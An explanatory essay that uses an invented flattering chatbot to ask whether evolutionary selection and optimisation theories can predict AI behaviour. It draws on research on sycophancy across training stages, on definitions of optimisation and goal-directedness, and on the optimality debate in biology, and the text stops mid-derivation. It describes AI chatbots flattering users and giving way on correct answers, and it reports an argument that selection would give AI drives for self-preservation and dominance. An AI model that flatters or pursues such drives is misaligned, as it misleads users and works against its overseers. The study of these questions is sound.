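# Evolution, optimisation and the prediction of AI behaviour

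## What is the dispute about?

Evolutionary theory explains how populations of living things change from one generation to the next. Several researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), hoping to predict how AI systems will behave as they become more capable. Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, who report his argument in *The Selfish Machine*, are not persuaded. Other critics hold that a theory of unplanned change in populations is of little use for understanding machines that engineers deliberately design and train. People on both sides tend to treat several claims as one, and an invented case helps to separate them.

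Suppose a company runs a chatbot that flatters its users. Someone shows it a weak business plan and it praises the plan; someone disputes a correct sum and it gives way. Researchers call this sycophancy. Four explanations suggest themselves:

- Human raters rewarded flattery. The company paid people to compare answers, they tended to pick the flattering one, and training then made such answers more frequent.
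- The training text contains flattery. The chatbot learned to write by imitating people, who often flatter one another.
- Flattering chatbots attract more use, and companies copy the chatbots that people use.
- The chatbot works out that flattery wins approval, and flatters for that reason.

The explanation from copying belongs to what we can call the population claim, that AI systems form a population that evolves. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) supports this claim by arguing that AI systems increasingly meet the conditions for natural selection. Its mathematical model does not assume that the systems reason about human welfare or choose to cooperate. A chatbot in such a population could flatter without representing anyone's approval, as long as flattering versions left more copies.

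A separate claim, the training claim, is that training a single system resembles natural selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likens the standard training procedure to a selective force that strengthens useful patterns in a network and weakens the rest. The explanation from raters is easy to compare to selection, because the answers that raters like become common and the others become rare. But training involves only one network, which leaves no offspring. Someone could accept either the training claim or the population claim and reject the other.

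The optimality claim is that explaining a behaviour requires showing what it optimises, which means, roughly, showing which quantity it makes as large as circumstances allow. The claim need not involve evolution. If the chatbot flatters because it has worked out that flattery wins approval, that quantity would be approval. The same may be true if it flatters because raters rewarded flattery. But if it flatters because its training text did, it need not be maximising approval or anything else specific to flattery. A defender of the optimality claim must then either find something that the imitation maximises, such as fidelity to the text, or deny that imitation explains the flattery.

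### Lewontin's three conditions

The population claim rests on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in the relevant respect (heredity). Lewontin wrote that the population will change as long as all three hold.

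His original wording required fitness itself to be heritable, but a heritable trait associated with fitness is enough. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes a population in which tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction.

Counting offspring can also mislead because it ignores how quickly individuals reproduce. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism whose members split in two, one type after one day and the other after two. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, but the fast type multiplies by 2 per day and the slow type by the square root of 2, about 1.41. After ten days, one fast individual has 1,024 living descendants and one slow individual has 32.

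Lewontin's conditions do not refer to genes, and he allowed for cultural inheritance. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates undergo selection even when they have more broth than they can use. This generality tempts people to apply the conditions to software. But Lewontin warned that biologists had readily extended natural selection to molecules, populations and species with almost no direct verification.

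Another issue with software is where the variants come from. Biological mutation is random in the sense that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help. Engineers, by contrast, design new versions of a chatbot with their effects in mind, which is directed variation. Godfrey-Smith holds that selection can also act on directed variation, but that it may then explain less. If a company tried a thousand random changes and kept the one that users liked, selection would explain much of the chatbot's character. But if an engineer set out to build a chatbot that flatters users and succeeded on the first attempt, later copying would explain only how common the design became.

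Human choice does not by itself put AI outside evolutionary theory. Godfrey-Smith sees no important theoretical line between natural and artificial selection, since preference and choice also play a part in many natural cases. But human choice affects which traits will spread. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that people will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing resources and so which lineages grow.

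### What training does to a network

The training claim and two of the explanations of flattery depend on what happens inside one system. The core of a chatbot is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers set the weights by gradient descent. A program computes, for all the weights at once, which small changes would most reduce the network's error, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

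Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, describe the usual order of training. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to reduce an error, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the next word in a huge body of text. The network comes to continue text as its sources would, including their flattery. Supervised fine-tuning starts from these weights and adjusts them in the same way, using a smaller set of chosen examples, each an instruction with a suitable response.

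Preference training changes what counts as success. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between answers, and developers train a second network to predict those choices. The second network then scores new answers from the chatbot. This score is the reward, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Other methods train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some developers add a round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, for example in mathematics.

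Every training stage changes the same weights, so the effect of each stage depends on the earlier ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers the network would have given before that training. If pretraining and fine-tuning had produced a network that never flattered, raters would have had no flattery to prefer.

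### Tinbergen's four questions

Students of animal behaviour long ago faced a similar confusion between kinds of explanation. Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the field, distinguished four questions about a behaviour: what produces it on a given occasion (mechanism), how the individual came to have it (development), what it contributes to survival and reproduction (function), and how it arose in the animal's ancestors (evolutionary history). A bird's song, for example, may be both learned and inherited from its ancestors, and a full explanation includes both facts.

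*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review in *Nature*, applied the scheme to machines. Its example of mechanism is how a poker program represents the state of the game. Development covers the designer's choices, the training data and the machine's own experience, as when a trading program learns odd short-term strategies from the market's responses. Function covers whatever makes a machine more or less common. For example, a successful trading strategy spreads as its developers change jobs or as rivals reverse-engineer it. Evolutionary history covers the lasting effect of early decisions, such as choices in microprocessor design that still constrain computing.

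They did not treat the parallel as exact, because algorithms have a designer with an objective, and a single improvement to a driverless car can reach millions of cars in one software update. Their notion of function is also somewhat loose, since it covers both a machine's usefulness to people and its tendency to spread. These can differ, as when a chatbot keeps its users by flattering them but might do them no good.

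The four explanations of the invented chatbot sort as follows.

| Explanation | Tinbergen's question | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters rewarded flattery | Development | Raters show no preference for flattering answers, or preference training adds little flattery |
| The training text contains it | Development | A network fresh from pretraining does not flatter |
| Flattering chatbots are copied more | Function | Flattering versions gain no more users and no more successors |
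| The chatbot works out that flattery wins approval | Mechanism | Flattery stays the same whether or not approval is at stake |

All four explanations could be true of the same chatbot. It could have picked up flattery from text, had the habit strengthened by raters, come to use it by calculation, and been copied widely because of it. Only the two developmental explanations compete, and only over how much of the flattery was present before raters' choices began to shape the chatbot.

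The table has no entry for evolutionary history, though a candidate is easy to find. Larger commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning examples for the three models Yang and colleagues studied. Flattery may therefore pass from one model to another through data.

Evidence about mechanism is harder to interpret. In each of their three models, Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then added it while the model was writing. On a scale from 0 to 100, flattery rose from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo 3. This identifies part of the mechanism behind flattery in at least two models. It does not show that any of them was working out how to win approval, because a habit of agreeing would also depend on some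 internal pattern.

### Prediction and redescription

A theory predicts a behaviour when it rules out some outcomes in advance, and merely redescribes it when any outcome would have fitted. Evolutionary theory can certainly make predictions. Lewontin reports experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube. With an inhibitor present, the ordinary molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. From those figures one can calculate that, if the two start in equal numbers with the inhibitor present and the ingredients last, the mutant will outnumber the ordinary molecule by about 1,400 to one after 41 minutes, and that without the inhibitor their proportions will not change.

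The claim that flattering chatbots spread because they are fitter predicts nothing if the only evidence of their fitness is that they spread. The same claim could be made about blunt chatbots wherever they are common. To predict a change, someone would have to measure beforehand how much flattery increases use and how closely companies model their next release on the most used chatbot. They could then use the theory to estimate the direction and rough size of the change, a prediction that could turn out wrong.

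Researchers have tested the explanation from raters in this way. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, reasoned that if human feedback teaches flattery in general, raters should prefer validating answers across the board, and that the strongest evidence would be a preference for them where the user is wrong. In three collections of human choices, people chose the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, but the margins were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. On invalid moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of validation in one collection and 2.3 points against it in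 another. Raters do sometimes reward flattery, then, but it seems to matter a good deal who the raters are and what the developers ask of them.

The same explanation implies that flattery should rise at the preference stage. Yang and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy in each of their models after each stage, which gave nine comparisons. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by 4.2 points on average. The fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. This counts against raters as the main direct source of sycophancy in these fairly small models, though raters may still have influenced them through the borrowed fine-tuning examples. None of the four explanations neatly fits OLMo 3's largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, which came in a later stage of reinforcement learning built around checkable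 answers.

A test can also show that what seemed to be one behaviour is two. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models from five lineages. Every pretrained model already deferred to a claim placed in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The pretrained models largely did not drop a correct answer when asked only "Are you sure?", but this behaviour appeared in every version with further training. Yang and colleagues, however, found that pretrained models often gave way under challenge. The difference may be due to wording, since the challenges in their study escalated to arguments and citations. Pretrained models also produce more malformed answers, which complicates scoring.

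Forecasts based on natural selection have not yet been tested in a comparable way, and they conflict. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI is selected for usefulness and so becomes submissive or sycophantic, with no desire for control. Hendrycks expects selection to produce drives for dominance. The disagreement is over which traits lead to more copies of an AI system, not whether selection can work in software. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), in which Boudry returns to the subject, accepts that it works there as well as in living things. Lewontin's three conditions do not specify which traits will be favoured, so that has to be found out case by case.

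## What does it mean to say that a thing optimises?

The optimality claim depends on being able to tell when a thing optimises, which is difficult. A ball released on the side of a bowl settles at the lowest point. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and a chess program wins games. Each reliably brings about a result that someone could describe as its goal. Most people would say the chess program pursues its result but the bottle cap does not. A good definition should account for this difference or give a reason to ignore it.

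### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and some way of weighing them, which can be as simple as counting. Optimisation power, in bits, is then:

log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

If only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one a process reaches, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, since 2^10 = 1,024. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so reaching an outcome in the top millionth takes about 20 bits.

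The number of bits depends on what would have happened without any optimisation. Suppose the chess program wins a game. If a win, a draw and a loss count as equally likely beforehand, the win is worth about 1.6 bits. If the baseline is random legal moves, and these would beat the same opponent once in 1,024 games, the win is worth 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore makes the baseline explicit by assigning each outcome a default probability.

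Taken alone, the measure also gives the ball a high score. In a bowl divided into 1,024 equal patches ranked by depth, a ball at rest in the deepest patch scores 10 bits. Yudkowsky avoids this result by requiring that there be no better description that leaves out optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, for example, it is unnecessary to add that it wants to. The ball and the bottle cap fail this condition because simple mechanics describes them well. The chess program passes for most observers, because they cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky accepts that this depends on the observer, and that a powerful enough mind could predict a human being mechanically.

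A commenter on the essay raised a further difficulty. If any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimiser was present, even though the chance of that outcome without one was only 1 in 1,024.

The researcher Daniel Filan wanted a definition that a programmer could apply to source code, to check whether a trained program is itself optimising. A definition that relies on the observer's ignorance fails here, because someone who has the code can compute what the program will do. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), he also criticises a simpler family of definitions, which say that a thing optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the thing were absent or behaving at random. The bottle cap passes that test, yet it is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. Filan concedes that this example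 does not refute Yudkowsky's account, because of the added condition. His liver is a harder example to dismiss, because it is not simple to describe and he would earn nothing without it, yet it seems wrong to call it an optimiser of his bank balance.

Definitions of this kind can also miss real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while a master stands unnoticed behind him, ready to take over if he falters. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, because the master would take over, yet Filan was plainly trying to win. He concluded from the earlier examples that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings, but he did not have one.

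### Returning after a disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a wide range of starting states, its basin, to a much smaller set of target states, and that continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. Flint therefore looks at whether the system recovers, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the result is.

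Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts from a guess x and reduces (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. Each step subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) from the guess. Starting from 1, the guess rises to 1.004 and continues upwards. If someone overwrites it with 2 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 1.984, and it still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. However, the basin is narrower than Flint supposes, because the program settles on −1.414 if someone overwrites the guess with −1.

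The ball in the bowl is a weak optimising system by this definition. It recovers from a push, but not from being turned into a cube. If a robot is instructed to get the ball to the bottom, the robot and ball together can also overcome a barrier. Flint sees a continuous range between the two cases. He adds that a tiny change to the robot's memory could give it a different target, whereas no comparably small change would redirect the ball. The bottle cap does not meet the definition, because the water starts inside the bottle and any that escapes does not return.

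Flint considers whole systems, so he does not ask which part does the optimising. A person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, and the person's liver is one of many parts it needs. The flattering chatbot could also be part of such a system. Even if no chatbot pursues approval, a company and its users might together move towards flattery from many starting points, because users stay with flattering versions and the company keeps what users like.

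Philosophers of biology had considered a similar definition decades earlier. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes how Ernest Nagel identified goal-directed processes by their ability to reach an end by different routes and to persist despite disturbance. Nagel thought that a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl should not count, and added a rather obscure condition to exclude it. Flint's definition includes it. Okasha thinks that no version of Nagel's approach has worked, partly because the same behaviour usually fits several goals. Freshwater plankton, for example, move up and down during the day mainly in response to light, but the benefit is probably that they avoid predators. An animal can also have a goal it cannot reach, as when a salmon swims towards a home stream that has dried up.

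### Trying options and steering

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that people use "optimisation" for two different things. Selection (in a wider sense than natural selection) tries options, gets feedback on each and ends with a good one, so the poor options it tried do not matter. Control has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile cannot fly several courses and then choose the best, so every adjustment affects the result. Measuring optimisation in bits is fairly straightforward for selection, because the options are given, but for control someone has to decide what else the missile might have done.

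A thermostat controls without selecting anything. A chess program does both, because every move it plays counts and it selects each one by searching through many possible continuations. Some researchers reserve the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally in this way, and this is the sense meant in worries about learned optimisers. Demski objects that this definition leaves out powerful controllers such as plants, which achieve complicated results with no apparent search. He calls the distinction between selection and control a rough one and says he is still somewhat confused about it.

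*Optimisation* argues that a system guided by predictions of outcomes will pursue its goal in new situations, while a system that was merely selected for achieving the goal often will not. For example, evolution favoured reproduction, yet people use contraceptives. The essay's examples make the claim plausible but do not establish how often it holds.

The table applies the three accounts to the four objects. Where a writer did not discuss an object, the entry follows from the definition.

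| Object | Yudkowsky | Flint | Demski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No, mechanics describes it better | Yes, weakly | Neither selection nor control |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Yes, together with heater and room | Control |
| Bottle cap | No, it is simply a rigid object | No, escaped water does not return | Neither selection nor control |
| Chess program | Yes, for an observer who cannot foresee its moves | Yes, against opponents it usually beats | Control, with selection inside |

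From here on, optimisation means a process that reliably moves a system from many starting points towards states that rank high on some measure. This definition is close to Flint's and leaves open whether the system has an internal representation of a goal.

### Treating a thing as if it had goals

An observer may find it useful to treat something as a goal-seeker without knowing what is inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which the observer predicts what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the physical stance, the observer predicts its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics.

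*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances on examples adapted from Dennett. Explaining a falling stone by its wish to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, whereas Newton's laws predict that path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a network from the Go program AlphaGo. The network can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and useful.

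As Okasha explains it, Dennett sees no sharp line between having goals and behaving as if one had them. But treating a thing as if it had goals can still mislead us. *Portia* spiders detour around obstacles to reach their prey, and seem to study the ground first. Okasha reports experiments which found that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view. An observer who thought they were planning would expect them to succeed even where the rule fails.

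Experiments can sometimes show whether a behaviour is aimed at a goal or is a habit. Okasha describes Dickinson's test on rats that press a lever for a reward. The experimenter makes the reward unattractive to the rat. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. The equivalent test for the chatbot would be to remove the approval and see whether the flattery continues.

### Every behaviour is optimal for something

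In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out a basic problem with inferring a goal from behaviour, which is that any behaviour is optimal for some reward. Suppose a system receives the same reward c at every step, and each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. Its total reward is c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c ÷ (1 − γ) whatever the system does. No other behaviour would have earned more, so the system's behaviour is optimal.

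Even if constant rewards are excluded, every system still maximises some reward, such as one that is 1 when the system does what it in fact did and 0 otherwise. This is true of both flattering and blunt chatbots, so knowing that a chatbot optimises something does not help predict whether it will flatter. A reply to Filan's Go example suggests allowing only goals that are simple to state in some agreed language. That would exclude a goal that just lists everything the chatbot did, but not the constant reward, which is as simple as a goal can be. To exclude both, a theory must also require the goal to help predict the behaviour.

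Orseau and colleagues build both requirements into a calculation. They compare hypotheses that a system is a device, which maps inputs to outputs, with hypotheses that it is an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is A ÷ (A + D), where A is the average probability that the agent hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same average for the device hypotheses. If A were 0.009 and D were 0.001, the probability would be 90%.

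They tested the idea on a triangle moving about a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Under the device hypotheses, it was reacting to its last move and to whatever was in the cell ahead. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules, including one for following walls. Some paths were better described by device hypotheses, others by agent hypotheses.

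In this calculation, a constant reward makes every move equally good, so the hypothesis gives each of the four moves a probability of one quarter, which is no better than guessing. For larger collections of goals, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to goals that take longer to describe. The probability still depends on which goals and devices the observer includes, which is why they call it subjective.

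In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent, roughly, as a system that would have adapted its behaviour if its actions had affected the world differently. Dickinson set a similar test for rats, which had to learn to switch when food came to depend on a different action. The ball fails this test because it would roll downhill whatever the consequences. An ordinary thermostat also seems to fail, because it would keep turning the heater on even if the heater cooled the room. A chess program that searches would choose different moves if someone gave it different rules.

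### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that Kenton's method gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label the variables by hand. They propose a graded measure based on Dennett's idea. Behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict the behaviour. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation:

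MEG(π, U) = max over p in P(U) of E[ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour and U is the goal. At each decision, the system has information s and chooses d from n options. P(U) is a set of predictions containing, for every level of success at U, the most random behaviour that achieves that level. Including every level allows a clumsy system to count as goal-directed. The formula measures how much better the best-fitting prediction does than random guessing, summed over all decisions and averaged over what the system actually does.

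Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this choice a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing, which gives each direction a probability of 0.5, has an average of log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So would a mouse that always ran away from it, because the measure detects any systematic relation to the goal, including avoidance.

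A constant goal scores zero because it gives no reason to expect one choice over another. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. But the modeller still has to choose which variables the goal can refer to. If the goal may refer directly to the system's own actions, it can again be "do what it did", and any completely predictable system with a choice of options gets the top score.

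MEG gives the ball the same score as the perfect mouse, 0.69, if the ball is released on the left or right of the bowl, the direction in which it rolls counts as its decision, and reaching the bottom counts as its goal. A thermostat that is always right about whether to heat also scores 0.69 per decision. A chess program can score more per move because it has more options. MEG therefore restores some meaning to the claim that a thing optimises a named goal, but it does not distinguish the ball from the mouse, which requires a test like Kenton's or examining how they work internally.

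### Do language models have consistent preferences?

A simple way to look for goals in a language model is to ask it to choose between outcomes and check whether a single scale of value fits all its answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave models pairs of outcomes described in text, asked which they preferred, and fitted a numerical value, or utility, to each outcome. It reported that larger models' choices fitted such a scale better.

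Unlike the bare claim that a model optimises something, a test of this sort can fail. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single ranking fits its choices. With three outcomes the test is weak, because a model choosing at random would avoid such a cycle three times in four. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and random choices would fit a single ranking only about once in ten million times.

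But a model can be consistent without caring about the outcomes. A program that always chose the longer of two descriptions would be consistent as long as no two were equally long. Rewording the descriptions would reveal this, because the program's preferences would change while the outcomes stayed the same. Swapping the order of the options would reveal a model's tendency to pick the first.

Language models' stated preferences change when questions are reworded, which weakens the case for treating a scale fitted to those preferences as a set of goals. Some instability is compatible with having goals, since people's answers also change with the wording. The useful test is therefore to measure how well a scale fitted to one wording predicts choices under another, and whether it predicts what the model does when it is carrying out a task and nobody is asking for its preferences.

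## Must behaviour be an optimisation to be explained?

Any behaviour maximises some quantity, so finding that quantity does not explain the behaviour. To give an optimality explanation, biologists state beforehand what the animal could do, what limits it and what counts as doing well, then calculate what it should do, so the explanation can turn out to be wrong.

### How long should a dung fly mate?

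The biologist Geoffrey Parker asked how long a male yellow dung fly should mate with each female. Males wait around fresh cow dung for females, which come there to lay eggs. Most of the females have already mated, but a new male's sperm displaces much of the sperm they carry. The longer he mates, the more eggs he fertilises, though each extra minute adds less than the one before. After mating, he guards the female while she lays, then goes to look for another.

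The possible strategies are the different durations. The currency, which is the quantity a male should make as large as possible, is eggs fertilised per hour, which stands in for fitness. One constraint is that searching and guarding take about 156 minutes between matings. The other is the curve that relates the length of a mating to the share of eggs fertilised. Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, describe it as 1 − e^(−ct), where t is the length of the mating and c is the rate of sperm transfer. They report that c × t is about 2.2, so the last male fertilises about 89% of the eggs. An average mating lasts about 36 minutes, which makes c about 0.061 per minute. A male's success per minute is then:

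(1 − e^(−0.061t)) ÷ (t + 156)

| Length of mating | Share of eggs fertilised | Share of one female's eggs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 70% | 24.0% |
| 36 minutes | 89% | 27.8% |
| 42 minutes | 92% | 28.0% |
| 60 minutes | 97% | 27.1% |

The optimum is about 42 minutes with these rounded figures, and Parker's own calculation gave about 41. Real males stop about five minutes early, but this reduces their success by less than 1%, so selection against it would be weak. An average of 20 minutes would have reduced their success by 14%, which would have been a serious problem for the model.

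The model also predicts that larger males should mate for less time, because they transfer sperm faster. A male who transferred sperm 50% faster should stop after about 32 minutes. Charnov and Parker report that larger males do mate for less time. A rival model, in *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly*, assumes that males optimise over a whole day, takes account of their sperm reserves, and predicts that larger males should mate for longer. Both models assume that the flies behave optimally, so the observations on size can't test that assumption, but they are evidence against the rival model's account of what the flies optimise and under what limits.

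Defenders of optimality models, of whom John Maynard Smith was the best known, use optimality as a working assumption and do not try to prove that animals are optimal. When a prediction fails, they conclude that they have misunderstood the currency, the constraints or the options, and they say the models are for finding such mistakes.

### Spandrels and stories

The danger is that a failed prediction never counts against the assumption of optimality itself, because the biologist can always add a constraint and try again. Gould and Lewontin (1979) complained in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* that when one story about a trait's usefulness fails, biologists usually look for another of the same kind.

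One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds by the biologist Barash. He put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and were aggressive towards their mates. The later times, they were much calmer. Barash reasoned that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested instead that the males had learned to recognise the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing the dummy to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

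Morton and colleagues later repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, and no male attacked his mate after inspecting the dummy. They conjectured that replacement females are scarce in that species, so a male who drove his mate away would struggle to find another, and concluded that both results were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

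They also argued that many features are by-products that were not themselves selected for. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, which leave tapering triangular spaces called spandrels where they meet. Any dome built on rounded arches has spandrels, whether or not there is a use for them, but the mosaics in St Mark's fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them.

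Living things offer similar cases. In some mites, flies and beetles, females reproduce while still larvae, and their young eat them from the inside. Selection seems to have favoured rapid breeding on short-lived fungi, so the mother's larval shape needs no separate advantage to explain it. Likewise, *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs for something, but that would not explain why they shrank. They may have shrunk because their growth was linked to that of the enlarged head and hind legs. Biologists can check this by comparing body proportions.

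Chance and history also shape what evolves. By Gould and Lewontin's figures, a new mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of becoming established, because most new mutations disappear by accident while they are rare. *Cerion* snails on windy Bahamian coasts have evolved thick, white, squat shells through 12 different combinations of growth patterns. The only reason neighbouring populations have different combinations may be how each happened to start.

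Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that selection obviously happens, and that the paper attacked the idea that it explains everything about the form of organisms. The dung fly model withstands the criticism better than the bluebird story because it gives a number that observation could contradict. But a good match would not show that selection alone was responsible.

### Testing whether selection is enough

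Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three views that people defend as "adaptationism": a claim about what selection has done, a claim about which questions matter most in biology, and a recommendation to look for adaptations in research. Maynard Smith's defence supports the recommendation, which could be good advice even if many traits are not optimal.

*Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) proposed a test of the claim about what selection has done. It distinguishes three statements about a trait: that selection played some role in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is locally optimal, meaning the best of the alternatives available in that population. Selection can be important without being sufficient. For example, if the fittest individuals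 are those that inherit different versions of a gene from their two parents, selection strongly affects the population but cannot make everyone like them, because some of their offspring will inherit two copies of the same version.

The test starts from a model in which selection is the only evolutionary force. The model's numerical prediction has to match the data within sampling error. A prediction that gets only the direction right shows at most that selection was important. The individuals also have to fit the prediction equally well. Suppose the best strategy is to do one thing 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A population in which 60% of animals always do the first and 40% always do the second has the right average, but no animal in it follows the best strategy.

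Orzack and Sober found only two sets of studies with the necessary data. One concerns a digger wasp whose females either dig a nest or enter another female's, and make about 12 of these choices in a six-week life. In a New Hampshire population, the predicted and observed mix of behaviours did not differ significantly (χ² = 0.608, with one degree of freedom). If the model were correct, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 44% of the time. Individual wasps also did not differ significantly from one another in their mix, so Orzack and Sober accept that the behaviour is optimal in this population. The same model did not fit a second population.

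With only 12 choices per wasp, however, real differences between wasps could easily go unnoticed. Nearly one in five wasps with no preference would dig at least eight times out of 12 by chance. Orzack and Sober warn that studying too few individuals, or observing each too seldom, makes optimality look better supported than it is.

Fig wasps give a less favourable result. A model predicts that their broods will contain more females than males under certain conditions. According to a review of *Adaptationism and Optimality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Herre, Machado and West found that the wasps usually follow the predicted trend but seldom match the predicted numbers. By Orzack and Sober's standard, this suggests selection was important but not that it was sufficient. Herre and colleagues add that biologists should test the model's assumptions before drawing conclusions from a match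 or a mismatch.

Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, consider both Orzack and Sober's hypothesis and their test seriously flawed. One difficulty is that Orzack and Sober want to add up results for single traits to find out whether most traits are optimal, but nobody has a list of traits from which to draw a fair sample. It is also unclear what counts as a trait. Gould and Lewontin point out that the human chin is the product of two regions of the jaw growing at different rates, rather than a unit. This is a problem for the general claim about most traits, but much less of one for a conclusion about one trait in a particular wasp.

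The general claim may not matter for most purposes. In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, Potochnik argues that biologists seldom use optimality models to claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait. More often they use them to represent the part that selection played. An optimality model can therefore help explain a trait that is not optimal.

### Zipf's law and the random typist

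The same dispute exists outside biology. In a long text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. This is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, although according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible*, the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup may have noticed the pattern first. The law is approximate, and the frequencies of rare words fall faster than it predicts.

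Zipf explained the pattern by least effort. He argued that speakers find it easiest to use a few all-purpose words, listeners find it easiest to have a separate word for every meaning, and a language settles on a compromise. *The eureka fallacy of optimization* (Holme, 2025) recounts how Benoit Mandelbrot turned this idea into equations and Herbert Simon then obtained similar distributions without assuming any purpose. In Simon's model, a text grows one word at a time. The next word is occasionally new, but usually it repeats an earlier one, with a probability proportional to how often that word has already appeared.

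In 1957 the psychologist George Miller offered an even simpler account, in which someone types at random. Suppose the typist hits the space bar on one keystroke in five and otherwise hits one of 26 letters, all equally likely. Any string of letters between two spaces counts as a word. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Each extra letter makes a particular word 32.5 times rarer, because the typist must hit a letter (a probability of 0.8) and it must be the right one (1 in 26).
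2. Each extra letter also makes the number of possible words 26 times larger.
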